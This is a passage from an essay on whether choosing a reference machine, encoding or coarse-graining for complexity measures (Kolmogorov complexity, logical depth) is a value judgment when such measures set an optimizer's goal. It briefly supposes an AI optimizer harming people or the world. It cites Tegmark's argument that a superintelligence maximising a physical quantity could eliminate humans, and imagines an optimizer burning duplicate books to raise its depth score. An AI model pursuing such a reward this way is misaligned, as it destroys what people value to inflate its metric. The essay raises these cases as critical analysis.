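Müller looked for a neutral reference machine by asking how easily machines emulate each other. His "bad" machine, which has the results of a million coin tosses built in, can emulate an ordinary machine after a single bit, but an ordinary machine needs about a million bits to emulate the bad one. He therefore proposed that unnatural machines are those that are hard to emulate.

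He defined a random walk to get a ranking from this idea. The walk starts at any universal machine. Feeding that machine one bit defines a new machine, which does whatever the first would do with the rest of its input, so each bit moves the walk from one machine to another. At least one of the two possible moves leads to a universal machine. If only one does, the walk takes it, and if both do, a coin toss decides. The same step then repeats from the new machine.

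Suppose that in the long run the walk spent a definite fraction μ(U) of its time at each machine U. These fractions would form a *stationary distribution*, which means that another step of the walk would leave them unchanged. Machines that are easy to emulate would get large fractions, and we could average over all of them:

P(s) = Σ_U μ(U) × P_U(s)

P_U(s) is the probability that U prints the string s when its input is a series of coin tosses. The complexity of s would be −log₂ P(s), and nobody would have to choose a machine.

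Unfortunately, no stationary distribution exists. Müller proves this with a sequence of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it behaves like an ordinary machine from then on, and otherwise it behaves like Mᵢ₊₁. A walk that starts at M₁ leaves the sequence with probability 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third. The probability that it never leaves is

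1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.29

So the walk has a substantial chance of never returning. Because every universal machine can reach every other, this alone makes the long-run probability of every machine zero. Müller compares the sequence to a computer virus, because each machine mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself.

His other proof is more important for designers. If we swap the zeros and ones in everything each machine prints, the relabelled machines emulate each other exactly as the originals do, so a stationary distribution would have to give each machine and its relabelled version the same weight. The strings 10111 and 01000 would then be equally probable. But there are infinitely many computable ways to relabel strings, and together they can turn any string into infinitely many others. All of these would need the same probability, which would have to be zero.

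Restricting the walk to a smaller set of machines can give it a stationary distribution, as in an example of Müller's. Every machine in his set resets to a chosen universal machine whenever a chosen word appears in its input. If the word is ten bits long, the walk spends at least 1/1,024 of its time at that universal machine. But someone still has to choose the word and the machine, and relabelling the whole set gives another set that works just as well.

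Müller thinks every other attempt will fail for the same reason. To measure the complexity of a box of gas, for example, we have to encode its state as a string. We could list the positions first or the velocities first, and write the numbers in various formats. Switching encodings just relabels the states, and nothing in the gas determines which labels to use.

This last step is an argument rather than a theorem, because the proof covers only methods that treat a machine and its relabelled version alike, and a designer could prefer some labels to others. Swapping all the zeros and ones changes any string's complexity by at most the length of a short program, whereas exchanging a string of a million zeros with a string of a million coin tosses changes the complexity of both enormously. Most people would call the first relabelling harmless and the second perverse, but saying that one is simpler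 than the other requires a reference machine.

### Small machines and natural encodings

In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike calls Müller's attempt remarkable but unsuccessful. Other researchers have tried to define "natural" less ambitiously.

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) suggest that a machine is natural if an agreed reference machine can run its programs with a short interpreter. They admit that there is no agreed reference machine and that looking for the most natural one is circular, but argue that the exact choice matters little as long as the machine is intuitively natural. Having a fixed reference point is therefore, in their view, more useful than having the best one.

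They also suggest assembly language, the low-level code that a processor runs, as a fairly unbiased standard. Someone who hides a long string inside a new programming language gains nothing, because the string reappears at full length when the program is translated into assembly. This standard works well against Müller's bad machine. But processors also reflect what people want from them. Many current processors have built-in encryption instructions because so much software uses encryption, and these instructions make encryption programs shorter.

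Rathmanner and Hutter also suggest arguing about encodings instead of machines. A universal machine takes a description of another machine, together with its input, and does what that machine would do. The way we write the descriptions determines how the universal machine behaves, so choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing an encoding. They think it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural, although they concede that the core problem remains. Even with a natural encoding for programs, we would also have to decide how to encode a box of gas.

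Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) show, in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, that one obvious way of tightening the definition of "universal" doesn't narrow the choice of complexity function. Kolmogorov required only that a machine's complexities be as low as any other machine's, up to a constant. Solomonoff required that the machine run any other machine's programs after a fixed prefix. This stricter condition excludes some machines, but they prove that for every machine that meets Kolmogorov's condition, some machine that meets Solomonoff's assigns exactly the same complexity to every string. They also note that some universal machines give every string an even complexity and others give every string an odd one.

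The remaining option is to choose one machine and stick to it. The mathematician Leonid Levin described one that he hoped would agree with other natural choices to within a few hundred bits. He would have preferred a few bits, but thought this would require a very explicit idea of naturalness, which is hard to supply. Bauwens and colleagues report that nobody seems to have used Levin's machine since. They see the appeal of agreeing on a machine, because "x is simpler than y" would then have an objective, if somewhat arbitrary, meaning.

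*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* tests experimentally whether different models of computation give strings the same relative complexities. Agreement would suggest that the choice of model matters less, but someone would still have to decide which models to compare.

Background knowledge might also reduce the dependence on the choice of reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest giving a predictor all of existing science before it starts, since that choice matters mainly when there is little data. Bauwens and colleagues mention large language models as a possible source of the probabilities that a reference machine would otherwise supply, although people would have to agree on a model and its training data. Either idea could work for scientists, but an extraterrestrial would have no reason to adopt a complexity score that depends on human science or writing.

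Müller now works around the problem. In McQueen and Müller (2026), *Realism about the external world*, he defends a theory in which a universal machine determines how likely each of your possible next experiences is. He counts a claim as a prediction of the theory only if it holds for every choice of universal machine. This mostly limits the theory to claims about long strings, and he accepts that "long" has no exact definition. He compares this to physicists' use of approximations that work when some quantity is "small".

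An optimizer can't use this rule, because it has to choose between particular worlds. For any two different records, the choice of universal machine can make either one more complex than the other. On every machine, a long enough record of coin tosses is more complex than an equally long record of zeros, but the length required depends on the machine, and no length is enough for all of them.

### Tegmark's question

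Stating the goal in physical terms may not let designers avoid value judgments. Tegmark hasn't found a final goal for the universe that is both well defined and desirable. He says a fully defined goal would specify how every particle should be arranged at the end of time, but physics may not have a well-defined end of time. A function that scored arrangements instead would have to cover more than a googolplex of them, most without stars, planets or people. Human experience gives us little idea how good such arrangements would be.

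He lists some quantities that designers could probably define in terms of particles:

- the fraction of all matter that is in the form of one organism, such as humans or *E. coli*
- "causal entropy", which stands for how many future possibilities remain open
- an AI's ability to predict the future
- the computing capacity of the universe
- the amount of consciousness, if a proposed physical measure of it is correct

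He adds entropy, which a closed system tends to maximize anyway. Without gravity, the result is a uniform universe in which nothing changes.

Tegmark doubts that any of these is desirable. He argues that humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so a superintelligent AI with such a goal could achieve it better by eliminating us. The argument assumes that the AI pushes its goal to the extreme, and it doesn't prove that no suitable goal exists. But it is a good reason not to expect that optimizing a physical quantity would protect people unless someone designed the quantity for that purpose.

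His list is also less well defined than he suggests. He means coarse-grained entropy, which depends on how states are grouped. The first item requires someone to choose between humans and *E. coli*, which is a clear value judgment.

Logical depth has a similar difficulty. Counting only "well-informed" effort would exclude pointless hash chains and make the goal more desirable, but Vidal and Delahaye would then have to define "well-informed" for every agent in the universe.

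### Combining the complexity of parts

Some of the choices look ethical from the start. Vidal and Delahaye imagine dividing the universe into components, such as humans, countries or galaxies, and list five quantities that we could maximize: the depth of the whole, the sum of the components' depths, the smallest depth, the largest depth, and the product of the depths. They call these conceptions global, additive, egalitarian, elitist and Nashian. (The last is named after the mathematician John Nash.)

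For example, suppose there are three towns. In world A, one town has a great university and the other two have very little. In world B, all three have a decent library. The depths below are invented and are in units of 10¹⁵ steps.

| Rule | World A (1, 1, 10) | World B (3, 3, 3) | Better world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole | about 10 to 12 | about 3 to 9 | A |
| Sum | 12 | 9 | A |
| Minimum | 1 | 3 | B |
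| Maximum | 10 | 3 | A |
| Product | 10 | 27 | B |

The depth of the whole depends on how much the towns have in common and on whether the reference machine can work on them at the same time. For instance, if the three libraries hold the same books, the whole is hardly deeper than one library.

The sum and the minimum rank the two worlds in opposite orders, and the definition of depth doesn't determine which rule to use. Vidal and Delahaye grant that the rules reflect different philosophical, political and ethical choices, and leave the decision to applied ethics. They say this isn't a weakness particular to their proposal, because someone who wants to maximize happiness has to make the same choice. That is a fair reply to a rival ethical theory, but two agents could still adopt organized complexity as their only value and disagree about whether to build the university or the libraries.

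The designers also choose what counts as a component. The sum counts two copies of a book twice if each book is a component, but the second copy adds almost nothing if the whole library is one component.

These choices also interact with the reference machine. Let world C have depths of 1, 1 and 6. Its sum is 8, so the additive rule prefers world B, which has 9. Now suppose we switch to a machine that needs t² steps to do what the old one did in t. World C's depths become 1, 1 and 36, which add up to 38, and world B's become 9, 9 and 9, which add up to 27. The additive rule now prefers C. Bennett's theory treats the two machines as roughly equivalent, yet for anyone who adds up depths, choosing between them partly decides how much inequality to accept. (The minimum, the maximum and the product rank B and C the same way on both machines.)

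### Where an object's history begins

Vidal and Delahaye also leave open how far back an object's history goes. They point out that measuring things by the solar energy that went into them raises the same problem.

The choice of starting point affects how people rank. Suppose evolution took a million units of computation to produce a newborn baby, and a lifetime of study adds ten more. If we count from birth, an old scholar has a depth of 10 and the baby has almost none. If we count from the origin of life, the scholar has 1,000,010 and the baby has 1,000,000, so they are nearly equal.

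Including the longer history would help Vidal and Delahaye avoid valuing a genius above an average person. But bacteria have been evolving for as long as our ancestors have, so a boundary that makes all people nearly equal may also bring a bacterium uncomfortably close to them. This comparison is uncertain because elapsed time is only a rough guide to depth.

Szabo (1994), in *Measuring Complexity*, raises a more basic objection. He says that logical depth objectively measures cost, and that calling something valuable because it is expensive is a mistake like Marx's labor theory of value. In his example, a cow's DNA is about as deep as a California condor's, and perhaps deeper if we think intelligent breeding improves on natural selection. The last condor would cost far more to replace than the billionth cow, because so many copies of the cow's DNA exist. But someone who needs a meal or a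 jacket would rather have the cow.

Szabo accepts that depth often correlates with value, since something that took a lot of design for one use is likely to be useful for another. Vidal and Delahaye make the stronger claim that an object is more valuable the harder it would be to rebuild. This is a value judgment, and designers make it before they fix any parameter.

Thinking of an object's depth as the work needed to replace it suggests that its history should begin with whatever else exists today. But then the starting point depends on the state of the world, which an optimizer can change. Suppose there are two copies of a deep book. Each takes little work to replace by copying the other, so the sum for the two is almost zero. If the optimizer burns one, the other can no longer be replaced by copying, and the sum rises to the full depth of the book. An optimizer rewarded for this sum would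 therefore burn every duplicate it could find.

### Is every choice a value judgment?

One could conclude that designers make a value judgment whenever they fix a parameter, however technical it looks. The philosopher Richard Rudner made the best-known argument for a view like this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

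Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists needn't accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted a hypothesis about what the probability is.

The reference machine gives a good illustration. Bauwens and colleagues discuss a way to test whether someone really tossed a fair coin. If a record of n tosses has complexity C, the strength of the evidence against a fair coin is roughly

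p = 2^C × 2^(−n)

where a smaller p means stronger evidence. Suppose a record of 1,000 tosses has complexity 970 on one machine and 990 on another. Then p is about one in a billion on the first and one in a thousand on the second. Whoever picks the machine may determine whether a court convicts somebody of fraud. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of using such a formula in court, because they expect ordinary programming languages to disagree by something like 10,000 to 100,000 bits.

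Rudner's argument also applies to coarse-graining. Designers who record temperature and pressure but not the arrangement of ink on paper have to decide that this description is good enough. It is good enough for building an engine, but not for an optimizer that controls libraries.

Still, the argument shows only that values affect how carefully designers should check their settings, not that every setting expresses a preference. If two reference machines would lead an optimizer to do exactly the same things, designers could choose between them at random without favoring anyone's interests.

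### Is simplicity only an epistemic convention?

Designers might reply that their conventions concern knowledge, not morality. Vidal and Delahaye call the preference for short programs an epistemic value, because scientists prefer simple models to complicated ones that fit the same data. A simple model is more likely to predict well, regardless of what anyone wants to happen.

Solomonoff's theory of prediction supports this. His predictor gives more weight to sequences that have short programs. If a sequence follows a computable rule, the total probability it assigns to wrong answers is at most about 0.69 times the sequence's complexity, however long the sequence continues. Using a machine on which the sequence is 1,000 bits more complex therefore raises this limit by only about 690. People who start with different machines end up making the same predictions, so they can treat the choice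 of machine as a convention.

Rathmanner and Hutter point out that nobody could build a machine like Müller's bad one without knowing the favored string beforehand. This is a good reason to reject the machine, and it requires no judgment about whether the string is valuable.

The defense is weaker when a machine determines a goal. Experience corrects a bad predictor because its predictions fail, but no later observation will reveal that a score gives a forest too little value.

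It doesn't always work for agents that predict, either. Experience never corrects an agent that uses Leike and Hutter's dogmatic machine, with its imaginary hell. In his thesis, Leike says that researchers looking for a natural machine should count this one as unnatural. That seems right, but the evidence against the machine is that the agent behaves badly, and we can't judge that without some idea of what good behavior is.

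Several levels of coarse-graining allow good predictions, so physicists choose among them according to what they want to know. An optimizer's designers would likewise have to choose a level according to what they want the optimizer to preserve.

Vidal and Delahaye also don't claim that their measure is purely epistemic. They say that depth contains two values, the search for short programs and the idea that an object is worth more the longer it took to appear. No amount of success at prediction supports the second value.

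### Do only changes in ranking matter?

A more precise view is that a choice is value-laden only if it changes which outcomes rank higher. By that standard, choosing a machine that adds a billion bits to every score is not a value judgment, because the ranking stays the same. Once the machine is fixed, the extra bits give the optimizer no reason to act differently.

On this view, the choice of reference machine is sometimes neutral. Suppose the complexities that two machines assign to a string never differ by more than 100,000 bits, the top of the range that Bauwens and colleagues expect for ordinary languages. The machines can then rank two worlds differently only if the worlds' complexities are within 200,000 bits of each other, or about 25 kilobytes. If the important differences are much larger than that, designers can pick either machine. They still need to exclude machines with strings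 built in, but they have epistemic reasons for doing so.

But the test has to include risky options. Suppose an optimizer can choose between a certain depth of 6 and an even chance of 10 or 0. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so the optimizer takes the certain option. On the machine that squares every running time, the certain option is worth 36 and the gamble is worth 50 on average, so the optimizer gambles. Both machines rank the three outcomes in the same order, but the optimizer chooses differently. A machine that idles for a billion steps after every step doesn't cause this problem, because it multiplies every depth by about the same number.

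The problem is much worse for coarse-graining than for program length. Take twenty coins again, and compare a row of twenty heads with a particular row of ten heads and ten tails. If we group rows by how many heads they contain, the first row has a negentropy of 20 bits and the second about 2.5. If we group them by how many coins differ from the second row, the two scores are swapped. We can turn one grouping into the other by swapping the words "heads" and "tails" for ten of the coins. A relabelling this simple could change program lengths only slightly, but here it changes each score by about 17.5 bits.

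One objection to using rankings as the test is that a ranking can change because we corrected a mistake. If we replace a faulty thermometer, we may change our minds about which of two cities is hotter, but we haven't made a value judgment, because there is a fact about which city is hotter. So a change in ranking shows that a choice is value-laden only if there is no such fact.

Suppose an optimizer replaces every page in a library with random letters, using the same amount of ink. A grouping based only on temperature, pressure and chemical composition gives the library the same score, while a grouping that distinguishes texts can give it a different one. Both groupings describe the ink correctly, so the designers can't choose between them by measurement and have to decide whether the text matters.
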